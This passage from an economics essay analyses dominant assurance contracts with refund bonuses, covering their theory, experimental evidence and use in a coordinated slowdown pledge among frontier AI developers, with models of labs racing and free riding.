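The pool can also be too large. Call the target H and the pool B, and suppose that offers have just reached the target. A person who values the good at v and has offered x gains v − x. By offering a penny less, this person could sink the project and collect about x × B/H. They will leave the offer alone only if:

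*v − x ≥ x × B/H, which means x ≤ v × H/(H + B)*

Adding this up over everyone shows that offers can reach the target only if B is at most the total value of the good minus the target. Cason and Zubrickas (2017), in *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses*, describe this limit as the net value of the public good. In the ten-person example, the total value is $1,000 and the target is $800, so the limit is $200.

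- With a pool of $50, each person will offer up to $94. Many divisions of the $800 are possible, including one in which eight people pay $94 and two pay $24.
- With a pool of $200, nobody will offer more than $80, so the only way to reach the target is for all ten to pay exactly $80.
- With a pool of $300, nobody will offer more than about $73, and the offers can't add up to $800.

At the limit, everyone pays the same fraction of what the good is worth to them, here 80 percent. If one person valued it at $150 and another at $50, they would pay $120 and $40. Economists call these Lindahl prices and regard them as a fair way to divide the cost. Beyond the limit, there is no equilibrium in which everyone makes a definite choice instead of randomizing, according to the theorem as restated in *Referral-Embedded Provision Point Mechanisms for Crowdfunding of Public Projects* (Chandra, Gujar and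 Narahari, 2016).

Tabarrok's fixed bonus has no such limit, because a signer who withdraws to make the contract fail also gives up the bonus. The appendix to Tabarrok's paper shows that the equilibria stay the same even if F is greater than V − S. In a small group, however, a bonus that large could lead signers to pay someone else not to sign. Suppose the bonus is $30 and success is worth $20 to each of ten people. Once nine have signed, they would together be $90 better off if the contract failed than if it succeeded. The tenth would lose only $20 by refusing, which the nine could easily cover.

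A proportional bonus also gives people no reason to commit early when they can watch the running total, since a late offer earns the same share as an early one. Damle and colleagues predict that everyone will wait until the deadline and then compete for the bonus, which they call a race condition, and that projects will fail in practice as a result. They propose larger bonuses for early contributors. In one of their schemes, each contributor's claim on the bonus pool includes a supplement that shrinks by a constant factor from one contributor to the next. Developers who can see the list of signatories would have the same reason to wait, and a larger bonus for early signatures might lead some of them to sign sooner.

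### When people don't know what the others want

In Tabarrok's second model, people no longer know what the good is worth to everyone else. Each person has a value between 0 and 1, independent of the others' values. They know their own value, but only how likely each possible value is for anyone else.

Someone deciding whether to sign has to consider how many others will. If K or more others sign, the good arrives anyway, so its value doesn't affect the decision. The same is true if fewer than K − 1 others sign, because the good won't arrive at all. The value matters only if exactly K − 1 others sign, which makes this person pivotal. The expected gain from signing is therefore:

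*V × chance of being pivotal + F × chance the contract fails − S × chance the contract succeeds*

The last two chances assume that this person signs. They are the same for everyone, so only the first term varies between people, and it rises with V. Therefore, only people whose V is above some cut-off sign. A larger bonus lowers the cut-off and a higher price raises it.

Suppose that three of five people must sign, that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and that the price is about 0.36 and the bonus 0.20. The cut-off is then 0.5, so each person has an even chance of signing. If somebody exactly at the cut-off signs, the contract has about a 69 percent chance of succeeding and a 31 percent chance of failing, and there is a 37.5 percent chance that their signature is pivotal. On average, they gain about 0.19 from the chance of being pivotal and 0.06 from the bonus, and pay 0.25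 towards the price. The gains equal the payment, so this person is indifferent between signing and not signing, as the cut-off requires.

Because each person is as likely to sign as not, the contract gets its three signatures exactly half the time. Tabarrok found roughly the same result in larger groups, assuming that all values are equally likely, the good costs nothing to produce and the entrepreneur maximizes profit. The entrepreneur asks for about half the group to sign, each person signs with a probability of about one half, and the contract succeeds about half the time. Every failure is a loss, because a good that costs nothing is always worth producing. The entrepreneur also has to pay the bonus when the contract fails, whereas it never has to pay when values are known.

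In a large group, the bonus can no longer be tiny either, because almost nobody is pivotal and the first term in the formula nearly vanishes. The other two terms must then balance, which happens when the chance of success is about F/(F + S), where F is the bonus and S is the price. A bonus equal to the price gives a success rate of one half, in line with Tabarrok's result, while a bonus of a quarter of the price gives only one in five.

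The harm from uncertainty depends on how widely people's values vary. Tabarrok also considers 100 people whose values follow a narrow bell curve around one half, apparently with a standard deviation of 1/12. The best threshold then requires all 100 to sign, and anyone with a value above 0.243 does. Those numbers imply that the contract succeeds about 90 percent of the time, although Tabarrok reports over 99 percent.

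### The square-root limit

In a 1998 paper, Tabarrok put the entrepreneur's expected profit from a group of N people in proportion to N/2, assuming their values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. That would make the contract a good way to raise money from large groups. But jessicata disputed this result in a 2023 LessWrong post, *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, calculating that profit grows only with the square root of N.

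The correction follows from Tabarrok's own formula. If production is free, expected profit equals the cut-off times K times the chance that exactly K people sign. The cut-off is about one half and K is about half the group size, N, so the first two factors multiply to about N/4. But the chance that exactly half the group signs shrinks as the group grows, from about 8 percent with 100 people to about 4 percent with 400. Expected profit is therefore roughly 0.2 × √N.

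| People | Average total value of the good | Expected profit | Profit as a share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.47 | 19% |
| 100 | 50 | 2.0 | 4% |
| 400 | 200 | 4.0 | 2% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 20 | 0.4% |

A larger bonus doesn't help, because neither F nor S appears in the formula. In the five-person example, the entrepreneur could drop the bonus and cut the price from 0.36 to 0.27, and the cut-off would still be 0.5 and the expected profit 0.47. But the bonus does rule out the bad equilibrium in which nobody signs.

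The problem is not limited to Tabarrok's design. In *Strength in Numbers*, Xi and Xie (2021) studied all arrangements in which nobody can lose by taking part and everyone does best by reporting their true value. If people's values are independent, the most that such an arrangement can collect grows with the square root of the number of people. If the good's cost grows more slowly than that, a suitable design almost always succeeds in a large enough group. If the cost grows faster, the chance of success falls to zero as the group grows, under any design that covers its costs.

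David Hume argued in 1739 that two neighbors can agree to drain a meadow, because each sees that the project will fail without them, but that a thousand people can't. Tabarrok quotes this passage in Cato Unbound to disagree with it. He is right when it is known how much each person values the project, but Hume's pessimism about large groups is largely justified when those values are private and vary widely.

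Every signatory bears its own burden, so the total burden grows in proportion to the number of signatories, which is faster than the square root of that number. The limit on groups is therefore a problem for a pledge among hundreds of researchers, but it matters much less for one among five companies, since each company has a substantial chance of being pivotal.

The result also depends on three assumptions that might not hold for a pledge. The first is that some people place almost no value on the good. If everyone is sure to value it at more than its price, the original proof holds at any group size, even if nobody knows the exact values. The second is that the values are independent. Xi and Xie cite a 2008 paper by Grigory Kosenok and Sergei Severinov, which shows that an organizer can do much better if the values are correlated and the organizer knows how. Developers' views on a slowdown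 are probably correlated, because they see much of the same evidence about danger, but an organizer seems unlikely to know the pattern precisely. The third is that the arrangement has to pay for itself. A philanthropist or government willing to lose money could go beyond the limit.

In *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (Marginal Revolution, August 2026), Tabarrok presents refund bonuses as a challenge to the economist Paul Samuelson. Samuelson concluded in 1954 that no decentralized pricing system could provide the right amount of public goods, because people would pretend to value the goods less than they do. The 1998 paper distinguishes this problem from that of getting people to contribute, which is its main focus. The challenge to Samuelson is therefore strongest when everyone already knows roughly what the good is worth to the others.

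### Goods that come by degrees

In Tabarrok's example, the last inch of the dike raises its value from nothing to 900 per person. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, object that the result depends on such a jump. They argue that if the value of a good rises smoothly with the money spent on it, no assurance contract will keep it from being badly underfunded. Tabarrok had similarly limited the claim to goods that come in lumps, such as bridges and lighthouses, or whose best size can be worked out beforehand.

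The contract can create a jump of its own. If the entrepreneur will build nothing unless all ten people sign, a single refusal stops the project, even when the value of the good rises smoothly with contributions. But people may not believe that the entrepreneur would really build nothing if only nine signed.

Suppose that each $80 contribution makes a dike a little higher and adds $12 to the benefit that each of ten people gets from it. If all ten contribute, each gets $120 of protection for $80, a gain of $40. If one person refuses, the contract fails, but the other nine could still agree to build a slightly lower dike and gain $28 each. They have good reason to do so, and the person who refused would then get $108 of protection without paying. Anyone who expects this second agreement will prefer refusing to signing the original contract.

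More people can refuse for the same reason until only seven are left. Seven contributors gain $4 each, but six would lose $8 each, so each of the seven knows that the dike depends on them. The town ends up with a $560 dike, although an $800 one would have been better for the town as a whole. A refund bonus doesn't prevent this, because a $5 bonus is far less than $108 of free protection.

Buterin and colleagues concede that a payment to early supporters could help people coordinate when a project is worth little until it has substantial funding. They object to the claim that the bonus alone is enough to fund public goods.

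Whether the objection applies to an AI safety pledge depends on how much the danger falls as each developer joins. If any one careless developer could cause a catastrophe, a pledge that covers four out of five may be worth very little, and the fifth signature would make it much more valuable. If each developer that slows down removes a similar share of the risk, four signatories would get most of the benefit without the fifth. If the fifth refused to sign, the four would be tempted to go ahead without it, and a company that expected this would have good reason to hold out.

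## What experiments with refund bonuses found

In the simplest theory, everyone signs and nobody collects a refund bonus. In the laboratory, bonuses have usually made agreements more likely to succeed, but many attempts still failed and the organizer had to pay the bonuses. Tabarrok co-wrote three of the main studies with the economists Timothy Cason and Robertas Zubrickas, and said on Marginal Revolution that refund bonuses "work!" in their experiments. A separate team that studies farmland conservation also got good results in the laboratory, but found no clear effect when it mailed real offers to the public.

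### Raising money in two minutes

In the first test (Cason and Zubrickas, 2017), each person made a single offer towards a shared good. People responded to the bonus broadly as the theory predicts, but they also made systematic errors, which fit a model where people make a mistake more often when it costs them little. Liu, Li and Swallow read the results more skeptically in *Supporting Private Provision of Ecosystem Services Through Assurance Contracts in Environmental Markets* (2020). They say the bonus brought no significant improvement over a plain refund, except in some settings and rounds.

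A second experiment by Cason and Zubrickas, in 2019, let people contribute over a period of time and varied the number of projects competing for their money. *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2021) reports the largest crowdfunding test. Each group of ten students had two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars, worth six US dollars. Each student knew privately what the project was worth to them, a random amount between 20 and 100. Everyone could see the offers as they came in, and nobody could withdraw one. If the total reached 300, all ten received their value whether or not they had contributed; otherwise, contributors got their money back.

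Some campaigns offered no bonus. Others added 20 percent to refunds, either for every contribution or only for those made in the first minute.

| | No bonus | Bonus for all contributions | Bonus for first minute only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigns that reached the target | 43.5% | 60.5% | 67.0% |
| Average shortfall in failed campaigns | 86 | 29 | 50 |
| Average bonus cost per campaign | 0 | 21 | 13 |
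| Organizer's average return if the project costs 273 | 15 | 3 | 16 |
| Organizer's average return if the project costs 250 | 25 | 17 | 32 |

Both bonuses clearly raised the success rate, although the gap between 60.5 and 67 percent could be due to chance. Eight of the 13 groups for the bonus on all contributions came from the 2019 experiment, so the evidence for that bonus is only partly new.

When every contribution qualified for a bonus, the organizer had to pay bonuses in about 40 percent of campaigns, and a failed campaign cost about 54 experimental dollars. When only early contributions qualified, the organizer had to pay in 33 percent of campaigns, and a failure cost about 39. The last two rows of the table show whether the bonus would pay for itself if the organizer raised 300 for a project that cost less and kept the difference. The bonus for all contributions left the organizer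 worse off than no bonus. The early bonus did slightly better than no bonus when the difference was smaller and noticeably better when it was larger, but the estimates are imprecise enough that even the larger gain could be due to chance.

A safety pledge has no such margin, because nobody collects money when it succeeds. Whoever guarantees the bonus would have to pay it if the pledge failed, and would gain only whatever safety the pledge brings if it succeeded.

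The early bonus was cheaper mainly because people contributed earlier. Damle and colleagues had predicted that a bonus open until the deadline would make everyone wait, and the students did wait. With the bonus for all contributions, 94 percent of campaigns reached the point where one person could profitably have supplied the rest, compared with 65 percent without a bonus. But half of those campaigns reached it only in about the last ten seconds. With the early bonus, the typical campaign that reached it did so after 58 seconds and had a minute left to finish.

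Students kept contributing after the early bonus expired. In campaigns without a bonus, people were less likely to contribute in the second minute if others had given little in the first. Standard theory doesn't predict this, since a refundable early offer should not affect the final result. Cason and colleagues conclude that people treat early contributions as a sign of whether others will cooperate. Developers might treat early signatures the same way, and an organizer could encourage early signing by paying the bonus only to companies that sign in the first half of the signing period.

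An organizer could reserve the bonus for the first few signatories, but a similar limit worked less well in smaller trials with four groups each. A fixed bonus of 6 for anyone who contributed at least 30 produced a success rate of 63 percent. When only the first five people to contribute that much could qualify, the rate was 48 percent, barely above the rate without a bonus. A bonus of 3 without this limit produced a rate of 50 percent. A bonus for signing a pledge would resemble these fixed payments more than a percentage-based bonus.

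In crowdfunding, a generous contributor can make up for someone who gives nothing, but one developer's signature on a pledge can't replace a rival's.

### When refusing pays more

A land deal has the same limitation. A builder who wants to combine several plots needs every owner to sell, and no owner can sell a neighbor's plot. Each owner may also refuse, hoping for a better price once the others have agreed. Economists call this the holdout problem.

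Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas tested refund bonuses on this problem in an experiment published in the *Journal of Urban Economics* in 2026 and summarized in Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground*. Participants played owners who decided in each round whether to accept an offer for their asset. The sales went ahead only if enough owners accepted. If too few did, those who had accepted received a payment in the bonus version. Owners who held out could earn more than those who sold.

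This experiment is the closest to a pledge among rival developers, since each party chooses yes or no and several must say yes. Each may prefer to stay out while the others join, as a developer might if its rivals slowed down. Economists call this a volunteer's dilemma, because everyone wants the job done but would rather somebody else did it.

In the second half of the sessions, owners agreed to sell 35 percent more often with the bonus than without it, and the group met the threshold nearly twice as often. The summary describes the 35 percent as an increase in "the total number of sales", but this presumably means individual agreements, since completed sales should have roughly doubled, as successful deals did.

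These results are more encouraging than the basic theory might suggest. A bonus gives people no reason to sign a contract they know will succeed without them, but it can change the decision of those who don't know what the others will do.

The earlier invented example illustrates this. Five people choose at random whether to sign, and the contract succeeds if at least four do. With the $5 bonus, each person signs with about 59 percent probability and the contract succeeds about 31 percent of the time. Without the bonus, the figures are 50 percent and 19 percent. In this kind of equilibrium, people choose at random only because signing and refusing are equally attractive. The bonus makes signing more attractive, so refusing must become more attractive too. That happens only if the others sign more often, since a person who refuses gets the good only when all four others sign.

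In the example, the bonus raises each person's chance of signing by about a sixth, but it raises the contract's chance of success by two-thirds, because success requires several people to sign. In the holdout experiment, successes also rose much more than signatures.

A large relative improvement can still leave a low success rate. In the example, the contract fails more than two-thirds of the time even with the bonus. Doubling a success rate would raise it to 90 percent if it started at 45 percent, but only to 40 percent if it started at 20 percent.

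The bonus also doesn't determine who stays out. A land deal that needs most of the plots can succeed completely without the last one if the builder planned for that, but a safety pledge could still fail in its purpose if the one developer that didn't sign caused a catastrophe.

Some apparent holdouts may have received a bad offer. Winn and McCarter (2018), in *Who's holding out?*, ran land-assembly experiments without refund bonuses. When buyers faced no competition and could not force a sale, participants lost 18.8 percent of the available gains on average. Much of the loss came from buyers offering too little rather than sellers holding out for more. If a developer refuses a pledge because its terms are badly drafted, a bonus may persuade it to sign even though the terms are still bad.

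### What the offer of a bonus reveals

A company invited to sign a pledge may not know whether the pledge is any good. The offer of a refund bonus is some evidence that it is, because an organizer who expects the pledge to fail has more to lose by offering one. *Signaling Quality* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2024) compares the bonus to a warranty, which costs less to offer on a product that rarely breaks.

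Researchers tested the idea with 168 university students. In each round, two inventors each presented a project to two investors, and a project went ahead only if both invested. An investor who put $1 into a good project got a return of $3, and one who put it into a bad project lost it. An investor who kept the dollar out of the project earned a safe $1.50. Inventors knew whether their projects were good. Investors were warned of a bad project about a quarter of the time, and otherwise had to guess. The bonus was $1, which the inventor paid to an investor who had invested alone.

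In some sessions inventors chose whether to offer the bonus, and in others a computer assigned it at random. Inventors who could choose offered it for 70 percent of good projects and 31 percent of bad ones. Good projects got funding 45.9 percent of the time when inventors chose, compared with 17.5 percent when the computer assigned the bonus. Bad projects were funded at similar rates in both, at 12.7 and 13.5 percent. Most of the benefit therefore came from the offer signaling a project's quality to investors, and less from the money itself.

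A funder could send the same signal about a pledge only if it knew something the companies did not. For example, it might have asked developers in confidence what terms they would accept. A philanthropist who offered a bonus out of general enthusiasm for AI safety would be more like the computer.

The random bonuses also did harm. Investors who had received no warning put money into 59 percent of projects with a random bonus. On average they ended up with $1.99, including their original dollar, when staying out would have guaranteed them $2.50. A bonus can attract people to an agreement that leaves them worse off, and a developer that signed a pledge for that reason would have a motive to escape it later.

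Inventors underused the signal. Those with good projects earned $2.39 on average when they offered the bonus and $1.65 when they did not, yet they left it out 30 percent of the time. Cason and colleagues suggest this reluctance may help explain why refund bonuses are rare outside the laboratory. An organizer has to risk money before earning any, and may never have heard of the idea. The researchers also acknowledge that, as academics, they may be missing some practical constraint.

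### Hayfields

A few organizations have used refund bonuses in practice. Cason and colleagues mention that the crowdfunding site EnsureDone used them to raise money for itself, and that Próspera, a private city in Honduras, used them to produce local public goods. Neither case included a comparison group, so neither shows whether the bonuses made the difference.

Liu and colleagues ran a comparison as part of an effort to pay farmers to delay cutting hay so that bobolinks and other grassland birds could nest in the fields. They began with a laboratory version, in which groups of five to seven students could fund up to six units of a shared good. The first unit was worth about twice its cost, and each later one was worth less. Anyone who had offered at least a set amount towards the first unit that went unfunded received that amount as a bonus.

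The best scheme offered a bonus of 14 on each of the first three units, which was more than each person's share of the cost, 10. It raised the success rate from 80 to 95 percent on the first unit and from 53 to 77 percent on the second. A bonus of 10 made no significant difference on either. Many students offered exactly the amount that qualified them for the bonus, which suggests that the bonus influenced how much they offered.

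All five bonus schemes left the organizer worse off than offering no bonus, and only the best one avoided an outright loss, but the students gained more than the organizer lost. Li, Liu and Swallow (2021) conclude in *Assurance Contracts to Support Multi-Unit Threshold Public Goods in Environmental Markets*, the published version of the laboratory work, that a medium-sized bonus helps most for goods worth clearly more than they cost. *Assurance payments on the coordination of threshold public goods provision* (2022) reports strong evidence that assurance payments work better than a plain refund when there is only one unit to fund.

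In the field trial, held in Rhode Island in the spring of 2014, the team mailed 2,000 letters asking residents to help protect a ten-acre hayfield. About 1,500 of the letters reached an address. Every letter promised a refund if the campaign failed. Some also offered a bonus of $20 or $40 on top of the refund to anyone who had given at least a minimum sum of $40 or $60.

Sixty-six people donated $4,377. Neither the bonus nor the minimum significantly changed how many people gave. With an average of about 13 donors for each of the five versions of the letter, the trial could have detected only a very large effect. Liu and colleagues call the trial a proof of concept.

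Some residents in the trial told the team that the offer was not what they expected from a charity, a problem that laboratory instructions conceal. The team thinks people may wonder why a charity would pay them after its campaign had failed, and suggests presenting the bonus as a patron's thanks for trying. Developers' lawyers would understand the payment, but they would ask who was offering it and why.

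### From students to companies

Group size is the smallest difficulty in applying these results to AI developers. Pairs of investors, groups of five to seven and groups of ten all responded to bonuses, and the number of frontier developers is within that range.

Small errors matter much more under a unanimity rule, however. In the signaling experiment, when inventors chose to offer a bonus, investors who had received no warning invested 79 percent of the time, so both invested in a good project about 62 percent of the time. If five companies signed independently at the same rate, all five would sign only 31 percent of the time. In theory, everyone should sign when a pledge is clearly worthwhile and every signature is necessary, but none of these experiments tests that exact case with a group the size of the AI industry.

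If people make more mistakes when less money is at stake, a company board with billions of dollars at stake should make fewer careless errors than the students, who earned about $25. This could help a pledge that benefits every signatory, because fewer companies would refuse by mistake. But careful companies would also be better at spotting chances to free ride, and they would ignore a bonus that was tiny compared with the cost of slowing down.

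Students in the experiments had unequal stakes, but these changed with each project. A student who valued one project at 20 might value the next at 90, so no student always had the most to lose. Among developers, the leading company and the one trying to catch up may want different things for years, and each knows roughly what position the other is in.

Developers also deal with each other repeatedly, and the evidence on repetition is mixed. The signaling and farmland experiments reshuffled their groups every round, which kept participants from building reputations. The 2021 crowdfunding experiment kept the same ten people together for at least 15 rounds, and its success rate fell by roughly one percentage point per round, with or without a bonus, as people learned to wait until the final seconds. In the holdout experiment, the bonus still made a large difference in the second half of the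 sessions. Repetition doesn't seem to eliminate the benefit of a bonus, but it can lead people to delay more.

The students in the laboratory experiments could accept or refuse an offer, or choose how much to give, but they could not negotiate a different threshold, ask for an exemption or pay someone else to refuse. Companies and their lawyers could try all of these, and a bonus large enough to interest a company would also give it some reason to try to collect the money dishonestly.

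The experiments also didn't test whether participants would keep a commitment after the target was reached. Once a group of students reached the target, the software took their contributions and paid out the benefits, so nobody could back out. An owner who sells a plot likewise has nothing left to do. A developer that signs a safety pledge would have to keep it for months while watching whether its rivals kept theirs.

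## What signing would cost and gain a developer

In the ten-person contract, signing cost $80. A developer that signs a safety pledge instead releases new models later, earns less from customers in the meantime, and may lose its lead to a company that doesn't slow down. In return, it faces less risk of a catastrophe that would destroy its business along with everyone else's, and it can spend less on keeping up with rivals that have also slowed down.

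Three amounts describe the choice, each measured against the status quo, in which no pledge is in force:

- The joint gain (a) is what a developer gains or loses if the pledge activates with it inside. The cost of delay may outweigh the benefits, so a can be negative.
- The outsider's gain (w) is what it gains if the pledge activates without it.
- The cost of a failed signature (c) is what it loses by having signed a pledge that never activates.

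| | Pledge fails | Pledge activates |
|---|---|---|
| Developer signs | F − c | a |
| Developer stays out | 0 | w |

As before, F is the refund bonus. Suppose the pledge activates with probability p₁ if the developer signs and p₀ if it doesn't. On average, signing is worth p₁·a + (1 − p₁)(F − c) and staying out is worth p₀·w. The developer therefore signs if:

*p₁·a + (1 − p₁)(F − c) ≥ p₀·w*

If there is no refund bonus, and a developer loses nothing by signing a pledge that fails to activate and gains from being inside one that does, it will sign only if p₁/p₀ ≥ w/a. Here p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities that the pledge activates with and without the developer's signature, and w and a are its gains from being outside and inside an active pledge. For example, a developer that would gain four times as much outside as inside will sign only if its signature makes activation at least four times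 as likely.

Under the unanimity rule, p₀ is zero and w drops out. Without a bonus, a developer with a positive joint gain should then sign if the chance of activation is at least c/(a + c). If the joint gain a is $10 billion and the cost c of a failed signature is $1 billion, this threshold is about 9 percent.

### Why staying out can pay more

A developer that stays out of an active pledge gets most of the added safety, avoids the delay, and can take customers from the companies that slowed down. By contrast, the townsperson who stayed home while others built the dike saved only the effort of digging.

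Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs that each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three. The labs compete for a commercial prize, and each year's head start in reaching the most advanced AI multiplies a lab's odds of winning it against a rival by 2.5. In the main scenario, which Gan offers as an illustration, not a forecast, the dangerous period lasts 18 months if the labs race, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The common rule that is best for the three labs together would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance to 6 percent.

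The model's payoff formula implies the following approximate values for a lab, scaled so that a lab in the race is worth 100:

| Situation | Value of the lab |
|---|---|
| All three race | 100 |
| All three follow the common rule | 330 |
| The other two follow the rule and this lab picks its own best speed | 570 |
| This lab and one other follow the rule while the third picks its own best speed | 175 |

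If all three labs join, each gains about 230. If one stays out, it gains about 470, and the two that join gain only about 75 each. A developer's joint gain therefore depends on who else signs. The signing condition simplifies this by treating a as fixed.

In the racing scenario, a lab accepts another month of delay only if that month removes 33 times as much danger as the common rule would require. About nine-tenths of the lab's requirement comes from its fear of losing the prize, and most of the rest arises because the lab counts only its own third of the danger it creates.

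As was the case with outside evaluators, companies sign more readily when an agreement doesn't affect their position in the AI race. On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for each company to have internal safety controls, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties. As Gan points out, it also doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI, so companies that sign give up little compared with those that don't.

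### Five equal developers

Suppose five identical developers consider a pledge that needs four signatures. In this invented example, the joint gain is $10 billion, the outsider's gain is $40 billion, and there is no bonus or cost of failure.

As in the earlier four-of-five example, suppose that nothing settles which company stays out, so each signs at random with some probability q. A company that signs needs at least three of the other four to sign as well. A company that stays out benefits only if all four others sign:

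*p₁ = 4q³(1 − q) + q⁴ and p₀ = q⁴*

Signing and staying out are equally good when 10p₁ = 40p₀. Dividing both sides by 10q³ leaves 4 − 3q = 4q, so q is 4/7, or about 57 percent. The pledge then has a 43 percent chance of activating if a given company signs and an 11 percent chance if it doesn't.

The pledge activates if four or five companies sign, which has a probability of 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵, or about 29 percent. Each company gains about $4.3 billion on average, but would gain $10 billion if all five signed.

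The result is very sensitive to the outsider's gain, w. If w were $20 billion instead of $40 billion, each company would sign with 80 percent probability and the pledge would activate about 74 percent of the time. Anything that makes staying out less profitable, such as customers who prefer signatories, could help as much as making the pledge more attractive.

### What a failed signature costs

In this example, even a small cost of failure makes activation much less likely. If a failed signature costs $1 billion, each company signs with about 47 percent probability, and the chance of activation falls from 29 to 16 percent. Once the cost passes about $1.02 billion, the only equilibrium in which all five companies act alike is that nobody signs. To reach a different one, they would need a way to decide who stays out.

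Investors are one likely source of this cost. Martin writes in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above $1 trillion, though OpenAI had postponed its offering over safety concerns. For a company worth $1 trillion, a 0.1 percent fall in value is $1 billion. A company of that size would probably also have a joint gain well above $10 billion, and the ratio between the cost and the gain is what matters.

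Nobody has observed how investors treat a company whose pledge fails. The closest evidence is from September 14, 2026, the first trading day after Amodei called for slower development. Nvidia closed down 3.3 percent and AMD down 4 percent, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). But both companies sell chips to AI developers, so they would lose sales in a slowdown whether or not it helped those developers.

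Signing also reveals how much restraint a developer would accept. Rivals could use that in planning, and a regulator could ask why the company shouldn't accept the same restraint by law. Sealing the signatures would only partly prevent this because there are so few developers.

A failed pledge could also increase a developer's legal risk. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes and endorses Amodei's view that AI companies should remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they comply with new AI laws. If a developer signed a pledge to take a precaution, went without it after the pledge failed, and then caused an accident, the victims' lawyers could cite the signature as evidence that the company knew the precaution was needed.

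For some developers, c might be negative. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits chose Anthropic for its responsible practices, and that competitors become interested in a practice once candidates mention it. A company with that reputation might attract staff by signing even if the pledge failed. Its signature would then be weaker evidence that it wants the pledge to succeed.

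### The case that everyone would gain

In July 2026 Altman said that pacing AI development is "in everyone's interest", as Axios reported. If every company is delayed by a year, none loses ground to the others. Amodei argues that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time to make their models safe "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

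Gan's model supports this argument, because only differences in arrival dates affect who wins the prize. In the model, the benefit of a common rule also depends on the chance of catastrophe. At 75 percent, the rule more than triples each lab's value. In a second version, at 25 percent, the same formula gives an increase of only about a fifth.

A slowdown could also save a lot of money. Meta alone planned to spend $145 billion on computing infrastructure and other capital projects in 2026, about twice as much as in 2025 (Forlini 2026, *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*). Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, said that if progress slowed, the large cloud companies could stop building data centers and collect the returns on those they already have (Roytburg 2026, *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*).

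On the Monday morning after Amodei's essay, shares in Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose by between 1.4 and 2 percent while chipmakers fell. That fits Luria's account, but another analyst, Dan Ives, predicted that Meta and others would use the time to catch up if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down. Luria's explanation is a joint gain and Ives's is a gain for outsiders, and Meta's shares could rise under either. Amazon, which also spends heavily on data centers, fell 1.6 percent. Oil prices and interest rates also moved that day.

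Anthropic and OpenAI had no publicly traded shares whose prices could reflect how investors viewed them. They may have less to gain from the savings than Alphabet or Meta, whose large established businesses can support them while AI progress slows.

### Leaders, followers and laggards

A pledge could slow every developer by the same amount, which would preserve the leader's head start. It could instead stop every developer at the same level of capability until safety research catches up, in which case the leader would give up its head start.

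*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies something close to a ceiling on AI development. Two companies choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady speed. If either gets ahead of what is safe, both risk a disaster that ends their profits. In the cooperative equilibrium, a leader that has reached the limit of what is safe slows to the speed of safety research, the follower catches up at full speed, and the two then advance together. If safety research is far behind, the leader would rather race forever than wait.

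Gan's numbers allow a rough estimate of what a leader would lose by signing. A lab one year ahead of two equally advanced rivals has about a 55 percent chance of winning the prize, which falls to 33 percent once they catch up. Because the prize in the model is worth three times the rest of a lab's business, losing the lead cuts the lab's value by a quarter, assuming it survives. To compensate, a ceiling must raise the chance of survival by a third, for example from 70 to 93 percent, and by more once losses from delay are included. In surveys that Gan cites, AI researchers' median estimates of the risk are 5 to 10 percent. A leader that believed those figures would lose from such a pledge even if it removed the danger completely.

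A speed limit has the opposite problem, because it looks like a way to protect the leader. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that the company calling for restraint was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, while telling investors that its potential market was worth $30 trillion. In his second essay, Amodei responds to doubts about his company's motives by writing that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes has, but says that at other times Anthropic doesn't do the right thing, or does it because it has no choice. To the extent that a leader does care about harm to others, its joint gain is larger than its profits alone would suggest.

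A close follower can hope to win the race soon, which makes restraint harder to accept. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues modeled a frontrunner and a laggard that each either race or pause, and found that the two are most likely to both race when they are nearly level. Their model is about states, which also compete for military advantage, so it applies only loosely to companies. A follower may have reason to keep racing even when it wants a joint slowdown. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a follower that slowed down would take longer to catch up, and the leader would be less willing to wait for it.

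Laggards may be the most tempted to stay out. By Gan's formula, a lab one year behind two evenly matched rivals has about a 17 percent chance of winning the prize, and joining a speed limit would not change that. If it stayed out while the limit held the others back by two years, it would be a year ahead, with a 55 percent chance. Roussel and colleagues describe a similar case in which the frontrunner pauses because it fears a catastrophe and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a behavioral experiment in which participants who had fallen behind were also more inclined to choose the unsafe option. A ceiling would suit laggards better, because they could catch up without breaking the pledge.

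A developer's competitive position can change while a pledge is still collecting signatures. Meta had been trailing, but in October 2026 it released two models that it said had reached the frontier. In Meta's own tests, they outperformed OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in coding and memory. Forlini quotes an entrepreneur who said Meta had caught up "like overnight".

### Developers that doubt the danger

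Some developers may believe that even a perfectly kept pledge would leave them worse off. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this depends on the hazard, meaning the rate at which racing exposes both companies to disaster:

- If the hazard is low, both companies do better by racing than by pacing together, so the joint gain is negative.
- If it is intermediate, both prefer to pace together, but racing is still the best response to a rival that races.
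- If it is high, a company does better by slowing down for a while even when its rival keeps racing.

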